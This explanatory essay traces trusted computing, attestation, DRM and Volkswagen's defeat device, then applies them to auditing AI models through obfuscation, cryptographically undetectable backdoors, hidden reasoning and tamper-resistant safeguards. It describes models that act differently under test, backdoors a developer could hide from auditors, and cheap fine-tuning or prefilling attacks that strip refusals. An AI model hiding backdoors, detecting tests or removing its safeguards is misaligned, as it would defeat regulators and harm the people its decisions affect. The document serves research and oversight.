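Seth Schoen, staff technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, looked for a change to the design that would keep most of its benefits. Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* (2002) described the idea while he was still working it out. Schoen (2003), in *Trusted Computing*, gave the full argument. He accepted that isolated memory, protected input and sealed storage would make PCs safer, and rejected the claim that the hardware would block other operating systems. His objection was to attestation, and it runs roughly as follows:

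1. Other people have no reliable way to learn what software someone is running, so they cannot force that person to use the software they prefer.
2. This uncertainty almost always benefits computer owners.
3. Attestation would end it, because owners could refuse to send a report but could not change its contents.
4. The freedom to refuse would protect few people, since a company could turn away anyone who used it.
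5. Owners need to detect changes that somebody made without their knowledge. For that, nobody else has to learn about the changes they made on purpose.
6. Owners should therefore be able to decide what an attestation reports.

Schoen supported the claim about uncertainty with examples. Microsoft's MSN website had briefly blocked people who used other companies' browsers, and these users got in by making their browsers identify as Microsoft's. Samba's programmers had worked out how Windows file servers communicate and written a free replacement. With attestation, the website could have detected the disguise, and Microsoft could have prevented its software from working with Samba.

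His remedy was the owner override, a feature that lets a machine's owner choose the contents of its attestation reports. Schoen's *Give TCPA an Owner Override* explained how it would work. The chip signs the hashes it recorded as the machine started. An owner physically at the machine could tell the chip to sign other values instead, such as those of an unmodified copy of Windows. A virus could not do this because it would not be physically present or have the owner's credentials. In an office, the employer would own the machines and hold the credentials, so employees could not hide changes from it.

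The anonymous blogger replied that this was like letting anyone forge a certificate, and that attestation would become useless and be simpler to remove. That goes too far, because attestation would still be useful when a computer's owner has no reason to send a false report. An employer could learn that an intruder had altered one of its laptops, and a bank could warn a customer about a virus.

The blogger also objected that sealed storage can lock a file to one program without any attestation, and this objection is harder to answer. Schoen had listed sealed storage among the useful features, though he acknowledged that it could make lock-in worse. But the override as he described it changes only what the machine reports to others, so a file that a word processor had sealed to itself might stay locked.

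Schoen acknowledged that the override would prevent game companies from using attestation to stop cheating. It would also rule out projects that send calculations to volunteers' computers and need to trust the results without trusting the volunteers. He thought these losses were acceptable because PCs didn't support either use anyway.

CITP's *Fixing Trusted Computing*, a post on a Princeton technology policy blog, welcomed the proposal. Bill Arbaugh, a computer scientist who had helped invent the underlying technology, expressed a similar view of Palladium in eWeek's *Palladium Debate Heats Up*, calling user control the fundamental issue. Schoen reported, however, that TCG's member companies had resisted the override. A year later, EFF (2004) was still warning the group that TPMs could shift the balance of power within the PC, a risk that TCG's own design principles mentioned.

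Microsoft never released NGSCB in the form it had described. Windows Vista, released to businesses in late 2006, used the TPM mainly to protect disk encryption. By 2015 Stallman had concluded that the TPMs then in PCs were harmless, because attempts to use them for copy protection had failed. He withdrew this reassurance in 2022, when a newer version of the chip made remote attestation practical. By then Google's attestation service for Android phones was already preventing some banking apps from running on GrapheneOS, a modified version of Android. Schoen had predicted something similar for websites, and the freedom to refuse attestation can be of little use when an app requires it.

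### When the owner is the party to check

An owner override would let an insurer that ran the model on its own servers deceive its regulator without a stolen key. The insurer could install a cheaper model that rejects more claims and have the hardware report, with a genuine signature, that the audited model was running.

What the override does to an attestation depends on what the person checking it is worried about:

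| Who checks | Whose machine | The worry | Still useful with an override? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Its own, used by staff | Staff or intruders have changed the software | Yes, the employer holds the override |
| Bank | A customer's | A virus that the customer hasn't noticed | Yes |
| Film company | A viewer's | A player that makes copies | No |
| AI developer | The data-centre host's | The host copies the weights | No |
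| Regulator | The insurer's | The insurer has replaced the audited model | No |

Schoen wanted the film company's row to read "no". The developer's and the regulator's rows also read "no" because the override defeats any check on the owner, whether the reason for the check is good or bad. A host could use the override to obtain the key to the developer's weights without the special hardware that the WireTap researchers needed.

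Marking the false reports would not help, since a website that turned away people who refused to attest would reject marked reports too. A better compromise is for manufacturers to build the override into personal computers but not servers, and for regulators to accept attestations only from servers without it. Legislators could also restrict who may demand an attestation, so that an insurance regulator could require one from an insurer but a website could not require one from its readers. That protection would depend on the law, which a later government could change.

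Schoen's argument is much stronger for a home PC than for a server that decides insurance claims. It relies on the claim that uncertainty about a machine's software benefits the owner. That benefit is a good reason to preserve the uncertainty when the owner is a consumer facing a large software company, but a reason to remove it when the owner is an insurer and the people at risk are its customers.

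The critics knew that such cases existed. Anderson reported that Roger Needham, who had run Microsoft's research in Europe, gave the example of used cars, whose sellers should not be able to turn back the odometer. Anderson thought this a poor excuse for treating every PC user as an enemy. Cars later provided the best test of what happens when the manufacturer cheats.

### Copy protection and the law behind it

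Digital rights management (DRM), or copy protection, enforces a publisher's rules on a machine that the publisher does not own. This is difficult because the customer must receive the decryption key to watch the film. Schoen called attestation the linchpin of DRM because it would let a publisher check, before sending anything, that the customer's player obeyed the rules.

Determined customers usually do break copy protection, so publishers also wanted a law against breaking it. In 1998 the US Congress passed one, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which prohibits circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Software is a copyrighted work too, so the ban can cover the code in a printer, a games console or a car. Anderson observed that manufacturers were deliberately combining copy protection with accessory control. Sony's PlayStation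 used the same chips to check its accessories and to decrypt DVDs, so anyone who studied the chips for compatibility risked being accused of breaking copy protection.

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from Section 1201 on the advice of the US Copyright Office. EFF complained that the process was burdensome and that supporters had to return each time to renew or extend their exemptions. For the 2015 round, it requested exemptions to let people study and modify the software in their own vehicles. EFF (2015) argued that errors last longest in software that independent researchers cannot see, and that Section 1201 created legal uncertainty for those researchers' work.

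Car manufacturers replied that people with access to the code would break emissions laws. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sided with them in a letter, which a U.S. Copyright Office list of correspondence dates to 17 July 2015. According to Techdirt's *EPA Sides With GM In Telling Copyright Office*, the EPA feared that the exemptions would "slow or reverse gains made under the Clean Air Act" and make it harder to enforce the existing ban on tampering with emissions controls. Its concern had some basis, since it had already taken action against companies that sold equipment for bypassing those controls. But the agency was focused on owners and the companies that sold to them, and two months later it accused a manufacturer of breaking emissions laws.

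### Volkswagen's defeat device

On 18 September 2015 the EPA issued a notice of violation to Volkswagen. The company had installed software, known in US law as a defeat device, in diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015. The software recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Volkswagen's cheating worked because the car follows a published pattern of speeds during the test, on rollers in a laboratory. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, describes the main American pattern, which lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. Volkswagen's software used measurements such as time and distance travelled to tell whether the car was following a test pattern. If it was not, the engine's computer turned down some of the emissions controls.

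Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, were the first to notice something wrong, and they did so without reading any code. They analysed the cars' emissions in use and found high levels of nitrogen oxides. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* dates the analysis to 2014, before the EPA's letter to the Copyright Office. California's air regulator, CARB, credits the analysis with prompting the official investigations in *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Biodiesel Magazine reported that Volkswagen admitted to the defeat devices in September 2015, after the EPA and CARB demanded an explanation. The agencies had considerable leverage, because nobody may sell a new car in the United States without an EPA certificate.

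It is unclear how much copyright law helped Volkswagen. The EFF argued that the DMCA shielded the code from watchdogs. National Law Review (2015) questioned this, noting that the Act expressly preserves defences to copyright infringement. Exhaust measurements exposed the cheating, and Section 1201 does not restrict them. But the cheating lasted for years, and researchers who might have found it in the code had a legal reason not to examine it.

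Contag and colleagues later read the code in the affected cars' engine computer, which Bosch manufactures, and found things that no exhaust test could reveal. They relied partly on Bosch's technical documents, which car enthusiasts had been trading online to tune their engines. The documents showed that Bosch wrote the software and that each car manufacturer then adjusted it by setting numerical constants. The researchers found strong evidence that Bosch had created the defeat device and that Volkswagen had enabled it. They also found a simpler, timer-based defeat device in the Fiat 500X.

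They then wrote a program, CurveDiff, to look for the Volkswagen device automatically. It examined 926 versions of the engine software and flagged potential defeat devices in 406 of them, spanning eight years and more than a dozen models. The documents came from enthusiasts' websites, so the researchers could not be sure they were authentic, although they saw no sign of alteration.

Felix Domke, who co-wrote the study, has reverse-engineered the software of dozens of engine computers since 2015. In a 2025 talk, Domke and Burger explained how they turn such findings into expert reports for courts. The courts have often agreed that the suspicious logic was a defeat device.

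The EPA changed its own methods within a week of accusing Volkswagen. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* records that on 25 September 2015 it added screening for defeat devices to its compliance programmes. Kirill Levchenko, another of the co-authors, put the general lesson bluntly in UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests*: "Dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore." (A dynamometer is the set of rollers.)

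### What the Copyright Office decided

Despite the EPA's opposition, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2015), which appeared that October, included exemptions for vehicle repair and for good-faith security research on cars and several other kinds of device. Before the ruling, Andrea Matwyshyn, a law professor who had taken part in the hearings, said in Stanford CIS's *The EPA Opposes Rules That Could've Exposed VW's Cheating* that the Office had traditionally been cautious about reverse engineering but now recognised how much of the economy depended on sound code. The vehicle exemptions took effect only after a year, which gave other agencies time to prepare. In 2018 the security exemption lost its restriction to particular kinds of device, and it has remained in force since.

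AI researchers have had less success. In the 2024 round, petitioners sought an exemption for people who test generative AI models for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Copyright Office recommended against it, and the Librarian agreed. The Office found that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control over their own online platforms, and that an exemption from Section 1201 would not remove those difficulties. A company can close a researcher's account for breaking its terms of service whether or not copyright law allows the research. The next decision in the three-year cycle is due in 2027.

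### How far the comparison holds for AI

As with Volkswagen's engine software, someone who can only test a closed AI model from the outside has to assume that it behaves the same when nobody is testing. An insurer that could recognise an auditor's test claims could route them to a fairer model, and the model itself might behave differently if it could distinguish tests from real claims. The West Virginia researchers avoided this problem by measuring the cars in ordinary use. An insurance auditor can similarly examine decisions on real claims, if the insurer has kept records of them.

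In its letter, the EPA supported a lock on the code because it worried that people might tamper with their cars, and the same lock helped to hide what the manufacturer had done. A regulator worried about stolen weights could make the same mistake if it accepts a developer's case for sealing a model and doesn't reserve access for itself.

The case against copy protection applies less well to AI models. When someone breaks copy protection, a film studio loses some sales, and critics could reasonably say that this did not justify taking control away from millions of PC owners. A leaked model is more serious if it can help someone attack computer systems or make a weapon. Microsoft's researchers used the phrase "break once, run everywhere" for films that escape their protection, and it applies at least as well to model weights. Developers therefore have a better claim than film studios to protections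 that work against a machine's owner.

Anderson, Stallman and Schoen were defending individual owners against large companies. In the insurance example, the machine's owner is a data-centre host or an insurer, and the people who need defending are the claimants, who own none of the hardware. Giving the owner more power would not help the claimants, and might make it easier for the insurer to hide what it was doing.

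Outside researchers also have far less to work with when they study a closed AI model. Every Volkswagen diesel carried a copy of the engine software, and enthusiasts had already collected the documents that explained it. An exemption from copyright law lets researchers study such products. A closed model stays on servers that the developer or its partners control, so outside researchers need the developer's permission or help from someone with legal power over the developer.

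Even then, an auditor who obtained the weights of the insurer's model would be in a worse position than Contag and colleagues, who had Bosch documents that named the variables in the engine software and described what each part did. Training produces no such documents, and a developer that wanted to keep the model's workings secret could make the weights even harder to interpret.

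## Obfuscation: when access to the weights is not enough

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it still works but is hard to understand. It can stop an auditor who could get past encryption. A machine has to decrypt an encrypted model before running it, so an auditor with the key can read the weights. An obfuscated model runs in its obfuscated form, so an auditor could have every weight of the insurer's model, run it a million times and still not learn why it rejects valid claims from one town.

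Programmers have long obfuscated code informally, for instance by adding pointless steps. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, reprint a prize-winning example, a Morse code translator whose code looks like random typing. They joke that total unintelligibility is the natural state of computer programs. A trained neural network is already close to that state, because nobody wrote it. Cryptographers wanted something stronger than unreadable code, a proof that no reader could work out what was hidden in the program.

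### Two definitions

In 2001, Barak and colleagues set out the ideal version, virtual black-box obfuscation. The obfuscated program must compute the same function as the original, and anyone who can efficiently compute something from its code must also be able to do so just by sending it inputs and reading the outputs. "Efficiently" roughly means without an astronomical amount of work, such as trying every possible key. If a developer could obfuscate a model this way, white-box access would be no more useful to an auditor than black-box access.

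Indistinguishability obfuscation gives a weaker guarantee. If someone obfuscates one of two programs that have the same size and give the same output for every input, no efficient procedure can determine which program they obfuscated.

Suppose the developer could build the insurer's model either with an explicit rule that lowers the scores of claims from the town, or with thousands of small adjustments that produce exactly the same scores without mentioning the town. An auditor who received an obfuscated copy of the first version could not tell it from the second. The auditor therefore could not prove from the code that anybody had written the rule on purpose, although the unfair pattern would still be in the outputs.

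### The impossibility theorem

Barak and colleagues proved that no method can achieve virtual black-box obfuscation for every program. They assumed only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, which nearly all cryptography needs anyway. From these they built a family of programs with two properties:

1. Anyone with a working copy of the program, however scrambled, can quickly reconstruct the original source code.
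2. Someone who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot reconstruct it, or even guess one particular bit of it noticeably better than by tossing a coin.

The proof uses a program that outputs its secret when given a working copy of itself. Someone who holds the code can supply that copy, unlike someone who can only send queries. The theorem still applies if the obfuscator has unlimited computing time, or if the scrambled program only approximately matches the original.

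This does not guarantee that overseers can always read a program. The counterexample, which Barak and colleagues call "somewhat contrived", leaves open whether someone could obfuscate a particular insurance model. Amit Sahai, a co-author, later said in Communications of the ACM's *Better Security Through Obfuscation* that people had overinterpreted the result, and that many common kinds of software might still be candidates for obfuscation.

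### What indistinguishability obfuscation costs

The theorem did not rule out the weaker definition, but for more than a decade nobody knew how to meet it. A team that included Sahai published a candidate in 2013. Many other candidates followed, and cryptographers broke several of the new assumptions these relied on.

Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, proved that such obfuscation exists for all programs of reasonable size if four older problems are sufficiently hard. Two involve recovering a secret from linear equations that contain random errors. In one, called learning with errors, every equation has a small error. In the other, a few equations have large errors and the rest are exact. The third comes from elliptic curves, and the fourth concerns very simple generators of random-looking bits. Cryptographers had already used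 all four for other purposes, which is a good reason to believe they are hard, though nobody has proved that any of them is.

Obfuscation enormously increases the memory and time a program needs to run. Communications of the ACM cites a 2016 estimate for a program that only recognises a single 80-bit input. Obfuscated with techniques that experts now consider insecure, it would need more than 10 gigabytes of memory and three minutes to run. Sahai said the overhead of the 2020 scheme was too high even to estimate.

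*Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) removed one large source of waste. By the paper's estimates, a step that used to be a bottleneck became at least 2<sup>118</sup> times faster and now takes less than 10<sup>-31</sup> per cent of the total running time. The rest is still so slow that if the improved step took a billionth of a second, the whole calculation would last more than a million times the age of the universe.

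*Machina iO*, PSE's roadmap for research to make the method practical, set a third-quarter 2026 target of obfuscating a program that accepts 64 bits of input, or eight characters of text. An insurance claim may run to thousands of characters. No developer can currently hide a large model this way. Boaz Barak is optimistic about the long run because other cryptographic methods were almost as impractical at first and improved by about 20 orders of magnitude.

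### Backdoors that an auditor cannot find

A dishonest developer may only need to hide one backdoor in a model, not obfuscate the whole model. A backdoor is a mechanism that lets whoever holds a secret key change the model's decisions. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a company to train a model for loan applications. The model passes the bank's accuracy tests. The company then charges applicants to tell them which digits of the requested amount to change so that the model always approves the loan. A developer could sell similar help to people who file false insurance claims.

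Goldwasser and colleagues proved two theorems about how well a dishonest trainer can hide such a backdoor.

The first applies to any kind of model and assumes the auditor has only black-box access. If one-way functions exist, the trainer can produce a backdoored model that no efficient test using only queries can distinguish from the honest one. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the two models differ. This version makes no attempt to hide the backdoor's extra machinery, so someone who read the weights might still notice it.

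The second theorem covers white-box access, but only for certain simple models. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that this guarantee is stronger because an auditor with the weights can run every test available to an auditor without them, and many more. The main version of the theorem concerns random Fourier features, a training method that draws one layer of weights at random and trains only the next layer. This version assumes that certain problems about high-dimensional grids, known as lattices, are hard to solve. The same problems underlie much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Under that assumption, even an auditor who has all the weights and training data cannot efficiently tell a backdoored model from a clean one.

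No practical test of these models' weights, existing or future, can rule out a backdoor unless it breaks the underlying cryptography. An auditor also cannot certify that a model is robust, meaning that small changes to an input never flip its decision. A robust model could look identical to one whose decision on every input can be flipped by a small change.

Checking that the developer followed the agreed procedure does not help much. In the second theorem, the dishonest trainer uses the prescribed method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. An auditor would have to supply those numbers or get proof that they were random.

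### What the theorem leaves open

The white-box result covers networks with a single hidden layer of random weights, whereas a large language model has many layers, and training adjusts nearly all of them. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that a known random distribution also makes the auditor's problem well defined, because it specifies what clean weights should look like. Nobody has an equivalent description of weights produced by months of training. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), the 2022 work left open whether white-box undetectability is possible for models in general.

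Goldwasser and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not show the white-box backdoor would survive further training, and that anyone who sees one altered input next to the original can alter others in the same way. An investigator who caught a single fraudulent claimant could therefore learn how to trigger the backdoor.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) noted in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the main white-box backdoor, though undetectable, gives its owner no real advantage, because someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well.

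Their own result fixes this and extends to deep networks, under three conditions. The first layer must be random, stay fixed during training and compress its input. The later layers must roughly preserve the distances between inputs. The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The key's owner can then take any input and produce a very different one that the model treats as almost the same. In a small demonstration with pictures of clothing, the network placed an ankle boot and its altered version much closer together than it placed two ordinary ankle boots.

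This backdoor is in one respect harder to detect than the 2022 version, because the backdoored and honest models have almost the same statistical distribution. Even an auditor with unlimited computing power could tell them apart only slightly better than by guessing. Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest a benign use, in which a developer proves that it trained the model by showing that it knows the key. The result still does not apply to ordinary language models, which learn their first layer instead of fixing it at random.

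Researchers have also used indistinguishability obfuscation to plant white-box undetectable backdoors in much more general networks, including language models. These backdoors carry the obfuscation's computational overhead. Bogdanov and colleagues add that even the models without backdoors in this work must contain obfuscated circuits, and an auditor who found one in an insurer's model would have reason to ask why it was there.

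### How overseers can respond

How well a backdoor can be hidden depends heavily on who planted it. An outsider may be able to slip bad examples into a model's training data without touching its weights. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that backdoors planted only through the labels on training examples cannot have cryptographic protection. If training on labelled examples installs a secret rule for which inputs count as triggers, an auditor with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it this way.

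Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the secret was a single position in the list, the attackers' models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86 to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models reached 85 to 93%. When the secret involved all 16 positions in a way that is hard to learn, both sides stayed at about 50%, which is chance. The attackers' models had memorised many of their training examples but could not recognise new triggers.

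The proof holds only if the auditor already has examples of the trigger. An auditor may have some after an incident, but not when checking a model that seems fine. The proof also does not cover a developer that tampers directly with the weights or the random numbers. In the insurance example, an auditor who has examples can be fairly confident of unravelling sabotage by someone who only supplied data, but not sabotage by the developer.

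Overseers may sometimes be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. Their example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, asks the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and has it add the two results. The user repeats this with different random numbers and takes the most common answer. The attacker's chosen input never reaches the program, so it cannot trigger the backdoor.

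This works without access to the weights, so the insurer could do it. But it needs a task with a suitable mathematical structure, such as one whose correct answers lie close to a linear or polynomial formula. Judging whether a claim for a flooded kitchen is genuine probably isn't such a task. A simpler defence from the 2022 paper adds a little noise to copies of each input and averages the model's answers over them. This neutralises backdoors triggered by small changes to the input, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that needs larger changes.

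*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a defender who has the full model and a single input can tell if that input triggers a backdoor. It assumes that the trigger is chosen at random, since defence would otherwise be impossible. Under this assumption, the defender can succeed for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently. For small decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, the defender only has to check whether the input led to an unusually long series. But for programs in general, no efficient defence exists if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible.

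Christiano and colleagues study backdoors because they worry about AI systems that behave well in training and badly elsewhere, with no human attacker involved. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic obfuscation, but they think it could plausibly produce a model that is obfuscated in a looser sense. The overseer of such a model may have records of how it was trained as well as the weights. In their impossibility proof, a defender who knew the original key from which the attacker built the program could easily detect the trigger.

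Regulators should therefore ask for training records, including the code, the data and the source of the random numbers, as well as the weights. An honest developer could also produce a mathematical proof that it trained the model as agreed. Goldwasser and colleagues note that such a proof takes much more work than the training itself and best suits a company that only supplies computing power. A developer that also designs the training method, as in the insurance example, is much harder to check.

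### Models that need a key

Some researchers have tried to make a model useless to thieves by having its accuracy depend on a secret key. *Preventing AI Misuse*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reviews four such designs from 2020 and 2021:

| Design | What the correct key does | Effect of a wrong or missing key | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled inputs | Rearranges the pixels of each image as the model requires | Accuracy of 26% instead of 95% | Retraining on 2% of the original data recovers 20 percentage points |
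| DeepLock | Decrypts every weight | Random guesses | Predictions take more than twice as long |
| AdvParams | Restores 23 to 48 altered weights | Accuracy drops by more than 80% | A thief can reverse the changes by retraining |
| Hardware-assisted | Flips the sign of some neurons' inputs on a special chip | Accuracy drops by 70 to 80% | Retraining on a little of the original data restores accuracy |

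The experiments used small image classifiers, so they are weak evidence about large language models. A reader of the post raised the more basic objection that if the model runs on a thief's device, the key must be there too, and in most designs so must the working weights. The reader could not see how these designs improved on encrypting the weights when they are not in use, and suggested a secure enclave instead. The objection seems right for most of these designs.

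However, they can mislead auditors. A developer could hand over the weights of an AdvParams model without the key and truthfully say that it had disclosed the file it stores. The altered weights do not stand out, because their values are distributed much as before. The auditor would then study a model that behaves quite differently from the one the insurer uses. Running a few hundred past claims through the disclosed copy and comparing its decisions with the original ones would reveal the problem.

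### Scrambled models on phones

Developers have a stronger reason to scramble a model that runs on a customer's own device, where the customer can read most of the memory. The device's enclave is usually too slow to run the whole model. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) analyses schemes in which the rest of the device does the heavy multiplication using scrambled weights, and the enclave does the small amount of arithmetic needed to recover the right result. For example, the developer might shuffle the columns of a table of weights, and the enclave would put the results back in order.

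Developers can apply several such transformations one after another. The paper proves that the answers stay exact and that the enclave's total workload is just the sum of the workloads for each transformation, so the combination can still require little computation. Under certain conditions, the combination is also no easier to extract than its components.

Outside researchers can buy a phone and test its model without asking the developer, as they could with Volkswagen's cars. But a researcher who copied the model off the phone would get scrambled weights, which they could not unscramble without the enclave's secrets.

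### Reasoning that customers cannot read

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This text can show an overseer what led to a decision, though it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. Competitors can also use it to train copies, so some developers keep it from customers.

When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in September 2024, it announced that users would see a summary instead of the raw reasoning. It cited competitive advantage and user experience. It also wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, which meant leaving the text unpolished, and it did not want to show users unpolished text. Anthropic adopted summaries for its Claude 4 models in 2025. Its service also returned the full reasoning in encrypted form, so that a customer's software could send it back with the next request but the customer could not read it.

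Outside evaluators have had uneven access to models' reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, evaluated o1 in 2024 without seeing its hidden reasoning. In 2025 OpenAI let Apollo read the raw reasoning of later models for a joint study, and gave the evaluation group METR access to GPT-5's reasoning. Both arrangements depended on OpenAI's consent.

An insurer using such a model would have a decision, a summary written by a model and a block of encrypted text it could not read. If the insurer stored that text with each claim and the developer kept the keys, a regulator could later order the developer to decrypt the reasoning behind a disputed decision, and neither company would have to publish it. The regulator would need to require the insurer to store the text and the developer to keep the keys in advance, because a developer that routinely discards old keys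 could not comply with the order.

### Sealing the AI in

Homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it, could reverse the usual arrangement by giving the human overseer the key and leaving the AI unable to see outside the encryption. Paul Christiano, who later co-wrote the paper on backdoor defence, proposed in 2010 that people could run an untrusted AI this way. The AI's output would be unreadable until someone with the key decrypted it. In 2017 Andrew Trask, a researcher in privacy technology, published a tutorial that trained a small neural network with encrypted weights. Trask suggested that a human could then decrypt either the whole network or, more safely, only individual predictions.

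An overseer who holds the only key can effectively halt the system by destroying that key. The AI can go on running, but no one can use what it produces. The overseer can also use the key to inspect the weights and internal activity as well as the answers. Computing on encrypted data is far too slow for a large commercial model, but the delay might be acceptable for a dangerous experiment on a small one.

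The difficulty is deciding what to decrypt. An answer is useless until somebody reads it, and by then it can mislead or persuade them. The insurer would have to decrypt every decision to pay or reject the claim, so a model biased against one town would do as much harm as before. Decrypting the whole model for an audit would expose the weights to theft again.

An overseer could instead run an automatic check on each answer while it is still encrypted and decrypt only the verdict, which reveals just a yes or no. But someone has to decide beforehand what the check should look for, and encryption does not make that easier. If no auditor can find a backdoor in readable weights, a check that runs on encrypted weights will miss it too.

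## Models built to resist modification

Encryption and enclaves no longer protect a model once someone has a working copy of its weights. Some developers therefore try to train models whose safeguards survive even when an outsider can change every weight. If this works, it may also obstruct auditors, who alter models to find out what they can do, and anyone who later has to correct the model.

### Why safeguards come off so easily

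Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, usually on a small set of examples, to change how it behaves. At each step, a program measures how far the model's outputs are from the examples and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and an insurer might use it to adapt a general model to its own claims.

Anyone with the weights can also remove the refusals by fine-tuning. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on ten examples was enough and cost less than $0.20. Qi's team used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so keeping the weights secret doesn't fully protect a developer that lets customers fine-tune its models. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless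 data made models more willing to answer harmful requests.

The problem is worst for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and nobody can recall, and for stolen copies of closed models.

### Training against simulated tampering

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed a method called TAR, in which the developer attacks its own model during training. The developer first adds an ordinary safeguard. A program then fine-tunes the model for 64 steps as an attacker would, measures how much of the forbidden knowledge has come back, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attack recovers less. For dangerous knowledge, TAR repeats this cycle 750 times. The training looks for weights *θ* that minimise

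*λ*<sub>TR</sub> · E[*L*<sub>TR</sub>(attack(*θ*))] + *λ*<sub>retain</sub> · *L*<sub>retain</sub>(*θ*)

Here attack(*θ*) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over many different attacks. *L*<sub>TR</sub> is low when the attacked model still fails at the forbidden subject. *L*<sub>retain</sub> is low when the unattacked model still does well at everything else. The two *λ*s set how much each loss counts.

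TAR's first loss rewards the attacked model for being as uncertain as possible about the next word, and this defense eventually held up for the whole simulated attack. Models trained instead to make the attacker's error as large as possible produced enormous errors in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker then quickly recovered.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on a Llama 3 model from Meta with 8 billion weights. They used WMDP, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge related to weapons but not itself hazardous. The unprotected model answered 70.5% of the biosecurity questions correctly, and guessing would score 25%. After 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, the TAR model averaged 35.2%, against 64.9% for a model protected by an older method. However, TAR reduced the model's average score on unrelated subjects by about 10 percentage points.

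Later tests were less favourable. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, with 40 variations of each, and scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its general ability. Every model had a harmfulness score of at least 0.74 under its worst attack. The published TAR model reached 0.76, against 0.88 for the same model without TAR, but it scored only 18% on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, while the unprotected model scored 45%. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR to three models themselves, it slightly reduced the average harm on one and had no effect on the other two.

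Attackers may not need fine-tuning to get past safeguards like TAR. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that simpler attacks, such as writing the first words of the model's answer for it, succeeded 16 to 97% of the time because the harmful knowledge was still in the model.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a successor called PATCHER, which kept its lead over other methods as the attacks got longer. Outsiders have often overturned such results. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) list 16 unsolved problems with open-weight models in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In an earlier version, which Hossain and colleagues cite, they observed that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps,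 but that the best defences last only several hundred when others attack them.

### Removing knowledge, or never teaching it

A second approach, unlearning, is meant to remove knowledge of a subject from a model that has already learned it. One method, RMU, trains the model so that its internal activity on the forbidden subject resembles random noise. Another, circuit breaking, pushes that activity away from its original pattern. Both are designed to preserve the model's abilities in other subjects. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues found that 16 or fewer steps of fine-tuning could undo every unlearning method they tested that left the model useful.

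Developers can instead filter the subject out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch. The strictest filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what models trained to unlearn the subject could withstand.

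O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is modest in absolute terms, since their four fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours in total on two GPUs. They think attackers would have more trouble finding good data. The WMDP tests and training texts cost over $200,000 to make, and they contain only harmless substitutes for hazardous information.

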